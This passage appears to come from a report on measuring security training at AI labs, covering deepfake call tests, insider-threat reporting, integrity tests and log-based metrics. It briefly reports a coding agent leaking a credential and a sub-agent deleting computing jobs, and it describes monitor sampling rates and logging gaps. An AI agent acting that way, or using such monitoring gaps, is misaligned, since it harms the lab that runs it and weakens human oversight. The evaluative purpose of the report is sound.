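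A course that teaches staff to listen for unnatural pauses or watch for blurred edges is therefore training a skill that people are bad at and that better software will soon defeat. A more lasting lesson is to end the conversation and ring back on the number in the company directory, as in the worked example of the caller who poses as a colleague, because this works however good the imitation is.

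### Running and scoring a voice or video test

Like that example, a voice test measures whether employees check the request through a second channel, refuse it and report it. The lab first gets written consent from the person whose voice it will clone, and deletes the clone when the test is over. It also decides in advance what the caller will ask for and how the caller will answer the usual objections. The request should involve a dummy account, so that an employee who complies doesn't give access to anything real. An AI caller has an advantage over a hired actor because it can be equally persistent on the first call and the two-hundredth. A human supervisor should listen in and stop any call that distresses the employee.

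The lab then decides at random which employees hear a stranger's voice and which hear the clone, with the same script for both. If it does this with trained and untrained staff, it can see what the course taught. The figures in this example are invented, with 100 calls in each cell:

| Share who rang back before acting | Stranger's voice | Cloned voice of a colleague |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained staff | 40% | 20% |
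| Trained staff | 62% | 23% |

Here the course made people wary of strangers but had almost no effect on how wary they were of familiar voices. A lab that tested only with unknown callers would have judged the course a success.

Scorers should ignore an employee's later claim that she suspected a fake. Many will say so once they know, and a suspicion that did not change what she did would not have stopped a real attacker. An employee who rings back and learns that her colleague never called has passed, even if she believed the call was real until then. As with leaks, the scorer should not know who had taken the course.

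A test is more informative if it includes some genuine calls, in which the real colleague makes a real request that the rule covers. Staff who follow the rule and cannot tell the two kinds of call apart will ring back equally often after each. If they ring back after 60 percent of staged calls and 10 percent of genuine ones, they are probably recognising the exercise, and the 60 percent is weak evidence of how they would treat an attacker.

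Video tests work the same way but take longer to arrange, since the tester has to set up a meeting and use a live deepfake of a colleague. Most labs will manage a few dozen a year, too few for a reliable failure rate. The tests are better used to check whether people who can approve access to model weights or large payments follow the verification procedure. The scorer records whether the employee confirmed the request outside the meeting before acting on it, and how long it took anyone to report the meeting.

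## Testing whether staff notice and report insider threats

Reporting a colleague is riskier than reporting a phishing message from a stranger, because the colleague could lose his job and the reporter could lose a friend. In insider-threat training, staff still learn much the same response as for phishing, which is to recognise the warning signs and tell the security team. Most of what researchers know about whether people do this comes from the US Defense Department, which requires staff with security clearances to report worrying behaviour in colleagues.

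### How often staff report each other

Wood and Marshall-Mies (2003), in *Improving Supervisor and Coworker Reporting of Information of Security Concern*, interviewed 45 managers at 20 federal agencies, held focus groups with supervisors and employees, and collected earlier figures. They worked for the Defense Personnel Security Research Center (PERSEREC), a Defense Department research office. One earlier team had read 4,721 files from the background checks that people with clearances undergo every few years. Investigators learned something relevant from co-workers in 1 to 3 percent of cases where they interviewed them, depending on the agency, compared with 2 to 5 percent for supervisors and 16 to 29 percent for ex-spouses, whom they rarely interviewed.

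Most people with a clearance have nothing to hide, so some of this lack of reporting is to be expected. A study of 864 people who lost their clearances is better evidence, because in each case there was something to report. Co-workers supplied about 1 percent of the adverse information. Supervisors supplied 13 percent for military staff and about 5 percent for civilians and contractors. The people under review supplied 16 to 19 percent themselves.

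In the focus groups, staff said they would report an obvious threat but not a colleague's drinking, debts or low mood, because they saw no connection with espionage. "You don't want to play God," one supervisor said. A 1992 survey of 13,432 federal employees showed a similar pattern for ordinary wrongdoing. Of the 23 people who had seen a colleague take a bribe, 78 percent reported it, compared with 35 percent of the 281 who had seen someone use an official position for personal benefit. Two-fifths of those who had reported serious fraud, waste or abuse said they had suffered retaliation or threats of it.

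Wood and Marshall-Mies recommended a short list of behaviours that staff must report, and PERSEREC later drew one up. ODNI, which oversees US intelligence agencies, says on its *Personnel Security* page that the listed behaviours "require little or no speculation". But a clear duty does not guarantee a report. In *Personnel Security Underreporting*, Dickerhoof, Zimmerman and colleagues (2019) searched the Defense Department's security system for reports matching serious events that the department had already recorded, such as arrests and positive drug tests. Between 65 and 99 percent of events had no matching report, depending on the type of event and how many months the researchers allowed for the report to arrive. These figures are better evidence about managers and offices than about co-workers, because the events had already been recorded. Some reports may also have been filed under a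 heading that the researchers did not match.

Evidence from private companies is thinner. Holden, Munro and colleagues (2025), in *The pull to do nothing would be strong*, interviewed staff at 16 financial-services organisations and found that they wanted to report worrying colleagues, "but not at their own expense". Some said both yes and no when asked whether they would report one. Security Boulevard's *Insider threat reporting by the numbers* (2019) summarises a survey of more than 1,100 professionals by the training company Red Goat. Respondents were much more willing to report new employees and contractors than anyone else, and hardly willing to report senior staff. If the same holds at a lab, staff will be least likely to report the people with the widest access.

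### What colleagues had seen before the arrests

Jonathan Pollard, a US Navy analyst who spied for Israel, asked for so many Top Secret documents that the clerk who logged them had trouble keeping up. His supervisor thought he was a bad employee and wanted to get rid of him. Then a co-worker saw Pollard carry a package of Top Secret material out of the building on a Friday afternoon and get into a car, and reported it. Colleagues of Jerry Whitworth, a member of a Soviet spy ring, also saw classified papers where they should not have been and knew he took such papers home. They assumed he was catching up on work, and none reported him before his arrest. Similarly, when an engineer copies files to a laptop before a weekend, a colleague sees much the same thing whether she plans to work on them or steal them.

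Jaros, Rhyner and colleagues (2019), in *The Resource Exfiltration Project*, reviewed the cases of 83 people convicted of taking material from the Defense Department without authority. In 32 cases, somebody had noticed worrying behaviour or a change in behaviour before the arrest, and in 23 of these somebody had reported it. Of the 83 people, 21 had told a friend, colleague, relative or online acquaintance what they were doing.

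These figures probably overstate how often colleagues report, because a thief whose colleague speaks up is more likely to end up in court and so in the sample. Jaros and colleagues also relied on public records, which often leave out what co-workers saw, and they had no comparison group. Many employees who never steal also worry the people around them, and without knowing how many, nobody can say how strong a warning sign a change in behaviour is.

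Staff can notice warning signs and still fail to act on them properly, as happened with Jack Teixeira, an airman who posted classified documents online. CBS News reported that an Air Force inquiry had found at least four security incidents that members of his unit had not handled properly. The Air National Guard disciplined 15 people. According to the inquiry, some members of the unit had withheld details because they feared security officials would overreact. A course on warning signs would not have helped them, since they had already seen the signs.

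### Whether training changes reporting

No controlled trial of insider-threat training appears to have counted the reports that followed. Holden and colleagues call the evidence on the use and value of such reporting channels slim. Experts whom PERSEREC (2019) interviewed recommended clearer policy, more training with realistic scenarios, and consequences for supervisors who stay silent. The research organisation MITRE has developed job-specific descriptions of risk, called personas, to help supervisors make more and better reports without relying on a profile of the typical traitor (*Supervisors as a Security Sensor*). These recommendations and personas are not evidence that reporting increases, but a lab could test them.

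The closest well-studied training teaches students to step in when they see a risk of sexual assault. Heather Kettrey and colleagues reviewed trials of these bystander programmes in 2019. By their own account, participants intervened more often in the first months after training, but the effect had faded by six months. The programmes did not reduce participants' own offending. It is also easier to be sure that a person in front of you is at risk than that an engineer's odd working hours point to an insider threat.

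### Five measures and how each misleads

A lab can measure the number of reports about colleagues per member of staff, but this rate depends on how much concerning behaviour occurs, how much of it staff notice and how willing they are to report it. A rise after a course could come from a change in any of these, or from a news story about a spy at a rival company. Comparing trained with untrained teams over the same months controls for the news story. A lab can also log the date, source, kind of behaviour and outcome of each report. None of the agencies that Wood and Marshall-Mies visited kept data on how staff used their reporting channels.

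The share of reports that the security team judges useful takes account of unhelpful reports, but it can fall when things improve. If staff make 20 reports in the year before the course, 10 of them useful, and 60 in the year after, 15 of them useful, the share falls from 50 to 25 percent even though the team learned of more real problems. The judgement also depends on how thoroughly the team looks into each report. It is better to define "useful" in advance, for example as a report of a specific act on a specific date that led to some action, and to have the reports classified, as with leaks, by people who don't know who took the course.

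The time from first sign to report matters because most of the thieves in Jaros and colleagues' sample stayed active for months or years before their arrest. But an evaluator has to investigate to learn when the first sign appeared, and signs that nobody reports have no reporting time to measure. As with the staged calls, a good course can also make the average worse. If it persuades an employee to report something that has bothered her for two years, that late report raises the average time.

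Comparing how often groups of staff use the reporting channel should show where people are afraid to speak, but most teams are too small to compare. If a lab gets one report a year for every 100 staff, a team of ten has about a 90 percent chance of making none that year, however much its members trust the security office. Publishing figures for small teams can also reveal who made a report. Groups of a few hundred, such as a whole division or everyone who can access the model weights, are about the smallest worth comparing.

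Anonymous surveys are cheap and therefore popular. In one study that Wood and Marshall-Mies cite, four-fifths of the public said they would report a co-worker who broke security rules, half of them immediately and half if he continued after a warning. Nothing in the clearance files suggests that four-fifths of people actually do so. The 1992 federal survey more usefully asked whether employees had seen wrongdoing in the past year and, if so, whether they had reported it. The answers still depend on memory and honesty, but they give the share of observed problems that staff report, which a count of reports cannot.

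Dickerhoof and colleagues' method would give a lab another check that doesn't depend on what staff say. An evaluator could take events that another system records, such as a badge lost for a week or an unapproved visitor in a restricted area, and count how many of them anyone reported to the security team.

### Why more reports can be worse

Suppose a lab has 3,000 staff, of whom 3 are stealing or preparing to steal. A check, which could be a software alert or a colleague's judgement, catches 90 percent of real cases and wrongly flags 5 percent of everyone else. It will flag 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 of the guilty and 0.05 × 2,997 ≈ 150 of the innocent. Only about one flagged person in 57 is a real case, although the check sounds accurate. For half of the flags to be real, it would have to wrongly flag fewer than one innocent person in a thousand.

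This base-rate problem affects any search for something rare. A second check helps if it is independent of the first. If investigators examine all 153 people with the same accuracy as the first check, about 2.4 real cases and 7.5 innocent people remain flagged, so roughly one in four of those still flagged is guilty. In practice the second check is rarely independent, because the investigator starts from the same odd facts that worried the colleague.

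A course that makes staff more willing to report raises both the share of real cases they report and the share of innocent colleagues they report. For example, they might report 40 percent of real cases and 1 percent of innocent colleagues before the course, and 60 percent and 5 percent afterwards.

| | Real cases reported | Innocent people reported |
|---|---|---|
| Before the course | 1.2 | 30 |
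| After the course | 1.8 | 150 |
| Reports limited to specific acts | 1.2 | 3 |

The course leads to 0.6 more cases being found, but it also puts 120 more innocent people under suspicion. At ten hours per inquiry, that takes 1,200 hours, which a lab afraid of losing its weights might gladly accept. The greater harm is to the people under suspicion and to their managers, who may never quite forget that there was an inquiry.

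The last row assumes that staff report only acts such as copying protected files to a private device or entering a restricted room without permission, and that this catches 40 percent of real cases and wrongly flags one innocent person in a thousand. Under these assumptions, more than a quarter of reports are real. The figures are invented, but the reason for the improvement is general. Far fewer innocent people do these things than are in debt, unhappy or working at midnight.

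An evaluator should therefore never score a course only by the reports it produces. As in the voice tests, some of the staged situations should be harmless, such as a colleague carrying an approved device, and the score should include how often staff report the harmless ones.

### What an integrity test stages

There are too few real insider cases to show whether a training course works, so the remaining option is to stage some. The police have done this longest. DCAF's *Police Integrity Testing* (2020), a guide from a Geneva centre that advises on police reform, traces the practice to New York in the early 1970s. In a targeted test, the police choose an officer because of a complaint. For example, if colleagues suspect him of stealing from crime scenes, the testers stage a burglary, leave valuables at the scene and send him to it. In a random test, an actor stopped for speeding might offer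 a bribe, and observers record whether the officer takes it and whether he reports the offer.

Targeted tests, which are given to people under suspicion, catch more people than random tests. In New York in 1996, 45 targeted tests led to 12 criminal failures, while 355 random tests, involving 762 officers, led to none (U4's *The efficacy of undercover integrity testing in preventing corruption*). The consultants KPMG concluded that random testing was not worth its cost. That is right if the purpose is to catch corrupt officers, but a lab evaluating a course wants to know how ordinary staff behave, which targeted tests can't show.

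The New York random tests also had faults that a lab could repeat. In 15 of the 40 tests that reviewers examined, the officers never seemed to notice the bait, so they had not really passed. Officers were alone in 18 percent of the random tests, compared with 67 percent of the targeted ones, and people behave better with a partner watching.

A lab's test should copy the situation the course describes. A volunteer asks a colleague to let him use her logged-in computer "for a minute", or photographs a screen in front of her. The tester then records whether she objects, whether she reports it and how long she takes. Few people should know in advance: the volunteer, the head of security, a lawyer, someone from human resources and one person on the security desk, who can stop a report from leading to a call to the police. All staff should know that such tests happen, but not when. The lab should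 not use a real employee as the suspect without that person's consent.

It pays to score noticing and reporting separately. In this invented example, each group went through 100 staged events:

| | Reacted visibly, by objecting or asking about it | Reported it |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained staff | 40 | 20 |
| Trained staff | 70 | 21 |

Here the course taught people to notice the problem but not to report it, so more slides about warning signs would not help. They might need a reporting channel they trust. If staff readily report newcomers and contractors, as in the Red Goat survey, a test that uses an unfamiliar contractor as the volunteer will make the lab's reporting look better than it is, so some of the volunteers should be senior.

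### What police and banks learned from testing

Some results suggest that testing changes behaviour. In Romania, 28 percent of employees tested between 2007 and 2010 failed, compared with 16 percent between 2011 and 2013. Both figures mix random and targeted tests, so a change in who was selected for testing could explain the drop. In Moldova, officials reported 18 bribe offers and similar approaches in the seven and a half months before an integrity-testing law took effect in August 2014, and 158 in the four and a half months after, about 15 times the monthly rate.

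Moldova is the most encouraging case for raising reporting, but its results are hard to interpret. The authorities also ran 472 training sessions, so the effects of testing and training are mixed together. An official who suspects that any bribe may be a test has a good reason to report it, and some of the 158 offers may have come from testers. U4 also notes that some Hungarian traffic police responded to testing by demanding bribes from foreign drivers, who were less likely to be undercover officials.

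In finance, regulators have tested firms more than individuals. In 2012 Britain's Financial Services Authority sent mystery shoppers to 231 investment meetings at six banks and building societies. In roughly a quarter of the meetings, the adviser gave unsuitable advice or failed to learn enough about the customer. The tests concerned sales rather than theft. The regulator published the overall rate and had some firms review their past sales. In 2014 its successor fined one of them, Santander UK, about £12.4 million over failings in its investment advice.

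Police forces have mostly used integrity tests to punish individual officers, which has led to legal disputes. Entrapment means inducing someone to commit an offence that they would not otherwise have committed. In *Cavca v. the Republic of Moldova* (2025), the European Court of Human Rights held that an integrity test is not in itself entrapment, but that planning, carrying out and assessing one needs strong procedural guarantees. It found flagrant deficiencies in Moldova's test and faulted the country's courts for not properly examining the applicant's claim of entrapment. That case concerned a state and a fair trial, and a private lab has different duties, but the lab should still follow the practical rule that the volunteer may offer an opportunity once and must not plead, threaten or keep asking.

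Trust is harder to protect. Some New York officers reportedly became paranoid about handling valuables because of integrity tests. In Australia, the federal police found that random testing could harm morale and productivity. Their union opposed integrity tests, but if they were introduced anyway, it wanted an outside integrity commission to run them under strict rules, according to a Parliament of Australia inquiry. DCAF thinks clear communication can prevent the damage, and cites an Australian campaign that told honest officers they had nothing to fear. That reassurance is weak, because DCAF also warns that people can use the tests to discredit rivals.

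A lab that wants to evaluate training can avoid much of this by not punishing anyone. It can report results only for groups, delete names after scoring, and tell each participant afterwards what happened. It has to decide beforehand what it will do if a test uncovers something serious, such as an employee who offers to sell the file. Breaking a promise to staff that there will be no consequences would end the programme. The EU Code, which calls for periodic integrity testing, allows this approach.

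Labs would do better to avoid tests that use a fake regulator or a fake whistleblowers' charity to see who would talk, because such tests would give staff reason to distrust the real ones.

### The dispute over reporting colleagues

US officials want staff to report more. ODNI's *Bystander Engagement* tells employees that their role is "critically important" and encourages them to speak directly to a colleague who worries them or refer the matter to supervisors, medical staff or security. A 1985 commission on defence security wrote that in virtually every recent espionage case a commander or supervisor had known of conduct that might have mattered. Leopold Aschenbrenner has said that OpenAI's personnel staff called his worries about Chinese espionage racist, though OpenAI disputes much of what he has said about the company. If he is right, an employee can suffer for raising a threat that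 officials take seriously.

An article in HSToday, a US homeland-security publication, objects that organisations tend to assume that the person reporting is well informed, is unbiased and has no stake in the result. Taking such reports at face value makes false accusations more likely, even from people who believe what they say. The psychologist Theodore Sarbin, whose review Wood and Marshall-Mies used, argued that the official list of suspect behaviours treats unreliability as a character flaw that leads to spying, a view that research since the 1920s has contradicted. He also argued that asking people to inform on friends goes against one of the first moral rules they learn.

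Others fear that particular groups will be wrongly suspected. In 2015 federal agents arrested Xiaoxing Xi, a Chinese-born American physicist at Temple University, over emails to colleagues in China. Prosecutors dropped the charges four months later, after other physicists explained that the emails did not describe the restricted device. As far as is known, no co-worker had reported him, but staff who learn to associate espionage with one country will make the same mistake more often. Of the 57 thieves whose citizenship Jaros and colleagues could establish, 40 were native-born Americans. The other 17 may be a larger share than foreign-born people make up of defence staff, but reporters are probably more likely to mention a foreign birthplace than a domestic one. Even where ties to a country do raise the risk, theft is so rare that such ties are weak evidence against any one person. If 600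 of the lab's 3,000 staff had such ties and 2 of its 3 thieves were among them, 598 of the 600 would be innocent, and suspecting only that group would miss the third thief.

An evaluator can measure this bias by giving staff the same written account of a colleague's behaviour, with the name and background varied at random, and comparing how many would report each version. If the gap between versions is wider among staff who have taken the course, the course has made them more prejudiced as well as more vigilant.

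Dissent raises a similar problem, because warning signs such as anger at management or contact with outsiders also describe most whistleblowers. OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers shows how hard it can be to agree on whether contact with an outside expert is misconduct. Rosalind Searle, a professor who studies trust at work, discussed codes of conduct in a debate hosted by CREST, a British research centre on security threats. She said that formal codes can make people more inclined to excuse themselves from the rules if daily practice doesn't support them.

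The two sides agree more about reporting specific acts than about judging character. Staff in the focus groups said they would report an act that plainly threatened security, and such an act was decisive in both the Pollard and Whitworth cases. The evidence does not support asking engineers to judge which colleagues seem disloyal. A lab that limits mandatory reports to a short list of acts, and states that criticism, nationality and protected disclosures are not on it, will miss some early warnings, but most of those would have been false.

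### Reports as a route to help

That leaves the colleague who is drinking, grieving or furious about a lost promotion, whom the reporter worries about rather than suspects. Jeffrey Carney, a convicted spy, said in an interview from prison that if somebody had told his supervisor he had a problem, it "would have been enough to stop the process, at least for a while". He had an obvious interest in saying so. But 74 of the 83 people in Jaros and colleagues' review showed no sign of having taken the job to steal, and for 20 of them a setback at work, such as a demotion, contributed to the decision to steal.

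Wood and Marshall-Mies proposed that supervisors refer staff with personal problems to counselling and treatment, and report only real threats to the security office. They also wanted the office to protect the identity of anyone who reports, acknowledge each report, and tell whoever made it the outcome where possible. The Software Engineering Institute (2016), at Carnegie Mellon University, similarly argued that employers should reduce insider risk by supporting and engaging staff as well as by watching them.

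For a lab, this means separate help and security channels, with a published rule about what passes between them. A worry about a colleague's health goes to people who can offer leave, money advice or a different manager, and reaches security only if it involves one of the listed acts. Without that rule, staff will soon see the help channel as part of the security office. The evaluator counts the concerns raised through each channel, records the share that ended in help rather than discipline, and asks the people involved some months later whether they felt fairly treated. The evaluator also counts self-referrals separately, because agencies told Wood and Marshall-Mies that people reported themselves more often than others reported them.

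Offering help will not prevent every theft, because money was the most common motive in the 83 cases and the cause usually seems to have been greed rather than debt. Nobody has tested whether a help-first channel reduces theft, and a single lab has too few thefts to test it. But a lab could open the channel in some divisions before others and find out within a year or two whether staff raise concerns sooner when they expect the colleague to get help.

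## Using system records to see how staff handle weights and secrets

A lab's file stores, code repositories and door readers record thousands of ordinary acts every day, including some that security courses try to change. The lab already has these records and doesn't have to deceive anyone to get them. By comparison, it can stage perhaps a few hundred calls or suspicious scenes a year before staff come to expect them. However, security software is built to catch intruders and rarely records how many chances staff had to do the wrong thing. Without that number, an evaluator can count lapses but can't calculate what share of chances led to one.

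### Six behaviours and their denominators

In the table, a key is a string of characters that lets a program use a service, and a commit is a saved change to a code repository.

| Behaviour | Rate | What a course could change | What a technical block would change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trying to copy weights to a device the lab doesn't manage | Attempts per 100 people with read access, per month | Whether people try | Whether the copy succeeds |
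| Requesting access and not using it | Share of newly granted rights still unused after 30 days | How much staff request and managers approve | How long unused rights last |
| Keeping access after a project ends | Share of rights that holders asked to give up within 14 days of leaving | Whether people ask | Whether the right expires without a request |
| Putting passwords or keys in code | Commits with a working key, per 10,000 commits | Where engineers keep keys | Whether the key reaches the repository |
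| Pasting confidential text into outside AI tools | Pastes per 100 staff, per month | Which tool people choose | Whether the text leaves the network |
| Challenging strangers and unknown devices in restricted areas | Share that staff reported before the security team found them | Whether staff speak up | How many get in |

Lisa Thiergart, who co-leads an industry task force on AI security, said in a talk that researchers' laptops sometimes still held model weights, though she gave no figures (Thiergart (2025), in *Security*). Once software blocks copying, successful copies stay near zero whatever staff have learned, so the evaluator has to count blocked attempts. Anthropic's listed protections for weights include limits on outgoing bandwidth, control over the software on staff machines and two-person authorisation, and an attempt that runs into any of these should leave a record. Most such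 attempts are probably innocent, such as an engineer trying to copy weights because they find the approved machine too slow.

When counting access rights, the lab should exclude those that engineers hold for emergency duty and hope never to use. For rights that people keep after a project, the evaluator should record when the holder asked to give them up, because removal depends on the IT department. Jasmine Wang, for example, says that OpenAI's IT department never acted on her request to give up access. If so, a count of removals would have made her look careless.

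The denominator can reverse the result for pasted text. Suppose staff paste text into outside AI tools 10,000 times a month, and 200 of those pastes are confidential. After a course, most people switch to the approved internal tool, leaving 3,000 outside pastes, of which 90 are confidential. The confidential share has risen from 2 to 3 percent, but the number of confidential pastes has more than halved. Dividing confidential pastes by the number of staff, rather than by total pastes, captures this drop.

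An employee who walks past a stranger without speaking leaves no report, so missed cases have to be counted from another source, such as door readers, camera footage or security sweeps. If sweeps find 14 unknown devices in a year and staff had already reported 6 others, staff reported 30 percent of the known devices. The true share is lower if there were other devices that neither staff nor sweeps found.

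### Keys left in code

For *How Bad Can It Git?* (2019), Michael Meli, Matthew McNiece and Bradley Reaves scanned public code on GitHub for nearly six months. They found keys and other secrets in more than 100,000 repositories, with thousands of new ones appearing every day. About two weeks after a secret appeared, 81 percent were still there. Much public code comes from students and hobbyists, so the study can't show how often engineers at a lab make this mistake. It does suggest that people are slow to fix it, and a lab can also measure how long its own staff take to do so.

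The share of exposed keys that staff revoke within, say, an hour is a better measure than the number of exposed files they delete. In May 2026, the developers of LiteLLM, an open-source tool that connects programs to AI models, accidentally published a file containing a master key. They removed the file but never revoked the key, which would have made it useless. In October an attacker used the key to take control of the project's code and distribute a version that stole users' credentials. People downloaded that version about 49,000 times in roughly two hours (Martin, 2026, *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*). A lab that counted deletions would have recorded the May response as a success.

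A technical block can rule out a mistake that training only makes rarer. *Nearly 1 in 10 Exposed LiteLLM Gateways Accepted the Example "sk-1234" Admin* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that the security company Wiz tested 3,074 LiteLLM gateways that anyone could reach from the internet, and 294 accepted an example administrator key. Wiz sells protection against such errors, but it is clear about which gateways it counted. It tested only exposed gateways, whose administrators may be careless in other ways, so the rate among all gateways is probably lower. An installer that refused the example key would bring the rate for new gateways to zero without any training.

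AI agents complicate the count of leaked keys because they also commit code. TrustList's *Together AI says a leaked credential exposed stored prompt samples* (2026) reports that an AI coding agent put a credential belonging to Together AI, which hosts AI models, in a public repository, and that an outsider used it to download samples of users' prompts. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that Claude writes a large majority of the code that goes into production at Anthropic. Suppose engineers leave 20 keys in 10,000 commits. If agents then add 40,000 commits with 5 keys, the combined rate falls from 20 to 5 per 10,000, although the engineers are as careless as before. To judge a course, an evaluator has to measure the engineers' rate separately from the agents'.

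### Reminders at the moment of action

A lab can warn staff as they are about to make a mistake, instead of relying on what they remember from a course. The largest field studies of such warnings come from web browsers. Devdatta Akhawe and Adrienne Porter Felt (2013) analysed more than 25 million browser warnings. Users clicked past 70 percent of Chrome's warnings about insecure connections but only a third of Firefox's, so people don't ignore all warnings. The browsers had different users as well as different designs, so the comparison is at best suggestive about the effect of design.

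Felt and colleagues tested the design more directly in 2015 by changing the layout of Chrome's warning to make the safe choice more prominent. Nearly 30 percent more of all users stayed safe, but the researchers concluded that they had failed to make the warning well understood. On Kirkpatrick's levels, this would count as a change in behaviour with little learning.

Hospital staff who look up patients' records without a reason are a closer parallel to staff at a lab, because they too have legitimate access and know the rule. John Jiang and colleagues (2022) ran a controlled trial at an American medical centre with 444 employees whom a monitoring system had caught doing this. Of the 219 who got a warning email the same night, 4 (2 percent) did it again, compared with 90 of the 225 who got no email (40 percent). The email showed people that what they did had been noticed, so it probably worked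 mainly by making them expect to be caught. Such emails should help against curiosity and shortcuts, but the trial is weak evidence about a determined thief, who might just become more careful.

Warnings also become less effective with repetition. In a three-week field experiment that Anthony Vance and colleagues published in 2018, people heeded warnings on their phones less over time, though the decline was smaller when the warnings' appearance kept changing. A lab can watch for this by plotting the share of staff who proceed despite a warning against the number of warnings they have already seen. It should also check how many warnings were false alarms, since an engineer whose harmless text repeatedly sets off the filter has good reason to stop reading them.

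### A new control and a new course in the same month

According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, in August 2026 the company widened its monitoring of how staff use AI agents while also building a control to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker safeguards. If a lab launches a training course while making changes like these, its totals before and after the course will mix the effects of the training, the monitoring and the control.

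The cleanest solution is to randomly assign teams to get the course, the technical control, both or neither, and to record attempts separately from successes. In this invented example, the control is a scanner that stops 90 percent of commits containing a key. For teams without the control, the scanner runs silently and only records these commits.

| | Commits with a key, per 10,000 | Keys that reached the repository, per 10,000 |
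|---|---|---|
| Neither | 10 | 10 |
| Course only | 7 | 7 |
| Control only | 9 | 0.9 |
| Both | 6 | 0.6 |

A lab that introduced the course and the scanner together and counted only keys in the repository would see a 94 percent drop and might credit the course, but the scanner alone produces a 91 percent drop. With or without the scanner, the course reduces attempts to commit keys by 3 per 10,000 commits. Once the scanner is running, this keeps only 0.3 more keys per 10,000 commits out of the repository. The scanner also reduces attempts slightly, because engineers learn from having a commit blocked.

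Few labs will want to leave some teams without a technical control that works. They can turn the control on for everyone and delay only the course for half the teams, which still measures what training adds. If everyone has already received both on the same day, the evaluator can look at behaviour that the course covered and the control did not. For example, if a scanner checks code but not chat messages, and keys in chat also became rarer, the course is a plausible cause, though so is a frightening news story that week.

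### The people who aren't on the staff list

In April 2026 Anthropic gave about 40 companies access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too dangerous for general release because it was so good at finding software flaws. Bloomberg's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reports that a handful of people in a private online forum got in on the day of the announcement. One was an Anthropic contractor, and the group guessed the model's location from leaked information about the company's past practices, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez's *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (2026), which relays Bloomberg's account. Anthropic told CBS News that it was investigating access through an outside vendor's environment and had found no breach of its own systems (*Anthropic investigating possible breach of its Mythos AI model*).

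Anthropic's Risk Report of August 2026 describes what is probably the same incident. Contractors at data-labelling vendors exploited a flaw to get a key and used models outside their assigned work. The Next Web reports that the route stayed open for several weeks and gave access to Mythos Preview for about two of them. Anthropic learned of the access from an outside tip and closed it off within 90 minutes. Nobody took weights or customer data.

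Vendors had vetted the roughly 50,000 contractors who had access to Anthropic's human feedback platforms, where they converse with models and rate the answers. A training completion rate for Anthropic's own employees would have included none of them. If a hypothetical lab trained all of its 5,000 employees and gave similar access to 50,000 vendor workers, its 100 percent completion rate would cover 9 percent of the people who could use its models.

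As with completion records, the evaluator should therefore start from the accounts and keys that can reach an asset, so the denominator differs between assets. Vendor workers who can only chat with a model count toward the rate of model misuse but not the rate of weight copying. Partners with access belong in the denominator too. David Lindner, a security chief at another company, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that thousands of people at the 40 companies probably had access to Mythos. Outside evaluators also hold keys, and attackers stole one from METR and used about $600,000 worth of credits (The Hacker News' *Attackers Steal METR API Key and Consume AI Credits Worth About $600,000* (2026)).

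A course would probably not have stopped this group, but it might have led a colleague to report them sooner. To find out, a lab would have to train vendor workers, give them a reporting channel, and count their reports separately from those of employees.

### What the records miss

System records detect the copying of large files far better than the leaking of ideas. Thiergart pointed out that a valuable research secret can be a couple of lines of code. Someone can memorise those lines, mention them over dinner or photograph them on a screen. Prosecutors allege that Alfozan photographed confidential files at OpenAI. If recorded copying falls after a course, staff may have become more careful, or a few may have switched to photographing files with their phones.

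Gaps in logging are hard to notice because they look like good behaviour. For eleven months, a setting on Anthropic's feedback platforms switched off both the filters against biological weapons and the record of what those filters would have flagged. In another case, an employee whose AI use nobody was logging gave an agent an open-ended task, and a sub-agent deleted many computing jobs. Anthropic found out from the missing jobs, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Evaluators should check that logging was on before they treat zero recorded incidents as good news.

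Better detection produces the opposite error. Anthropic's monitors checked 25 percent of some coding agents' most consequential actions but only 0.2 percent of most other tool-use traffic. If a lab raised its sample from 0.2 to 25 percent, it would get about 125 times as many alerts even if no one changed what they did. Dividing each alert count by the share of traffic checked corrects for this if the sample was large enough to catch anything.

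The security team can measure the scanner's detection rate by planting harmless dummy keys. Suppose the scanner finds 30 of 50 dummy keys in spring and, after an upgrade, 45 of 50 in autumn. It also finds 60 real keys in spring and 72 in autumn. The raw count rises by a fifth, but the estimated true number falls by a fifth, from 60 ÷ 0.6 = 100 to 72 ÷ 0.9 = 80. The estimate will be wrong if the dummy keys don't resemble real ones.

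A later search can also change the count of past violations. US prosecutors said that Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, uploaded confidential files to a personal account from May 2022 to May 2023, and that Google discovered this only when it searched his network activity at the end of 2023. Evaluators should therefore compare trained and untrained groups using the same search, run on the same day.

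### Permission to watch

Labs are likely to record more. *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026) quotes Anthropic's plan for an "eyes on everything" state, in which the company logs all critical AI development and uses AI to search the logs for "concerning behavior by insiders", among other things.

The law limits how employers can monitor staff. EU data-protection law requires a lawful basis, usually the employer's legitimate interest, because staff can rarely refuse consent freely. The employer must also tell staff what it collects and why, and collect no more than it needs. In *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), the European Court of Human Rights ruled for a man whose employer had read his private messages before dismissing him, partly because the Romanian courts had not established whether he had been warned of the monitoring beforehand. In Germany, a works council, where one exists, has a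 say over monitoring technology. New York State requires employers to give new employees written notice of monitoring, and California's privacy law requires employers it covers to tell staff what personal data they collect.

If a lab's monitoring notice tells staff only that it uses logs to detect intruders, the notice may not cover using them to evaluate a course, so the lab should add that purpose. The evaluator doesn't need names, so one person can match the logs to the training records, replace each name with a code, and pass on only the team, the month and whether the employee had taken the course. The lab should also leave out any record of staff using its anonymous reporting channel or contacting a regulator, because exposing whistleblowers would do more harm than the evaluation could justify.

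attacksurfaceai, in *Closing the AI Security Gap*, recommends surveying staff widely about how tighter security would affect their work. Such a survey could reveal that people paste code into outside tools because the internal one is bad, which no log would explain.

Telling staff about monitoring can also change what they do, as the hospital's emails did. If a lab announces new logging in the same week as a course, it adds a second influence on behavior, so it should tell all staff about the logging some months earlier and start the comparison once the rates have settled.

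## Testing resistance to manipulation by AI systems

Lab staff spend much of the day asking AI models for opinions on designs, having them write code, and approving or refusing actions that AI agents propose. System logs record the approvals, but not whether the employee read the request or clicked out of habit. To find out, an evaluator has to show staff something they ought to refuse.

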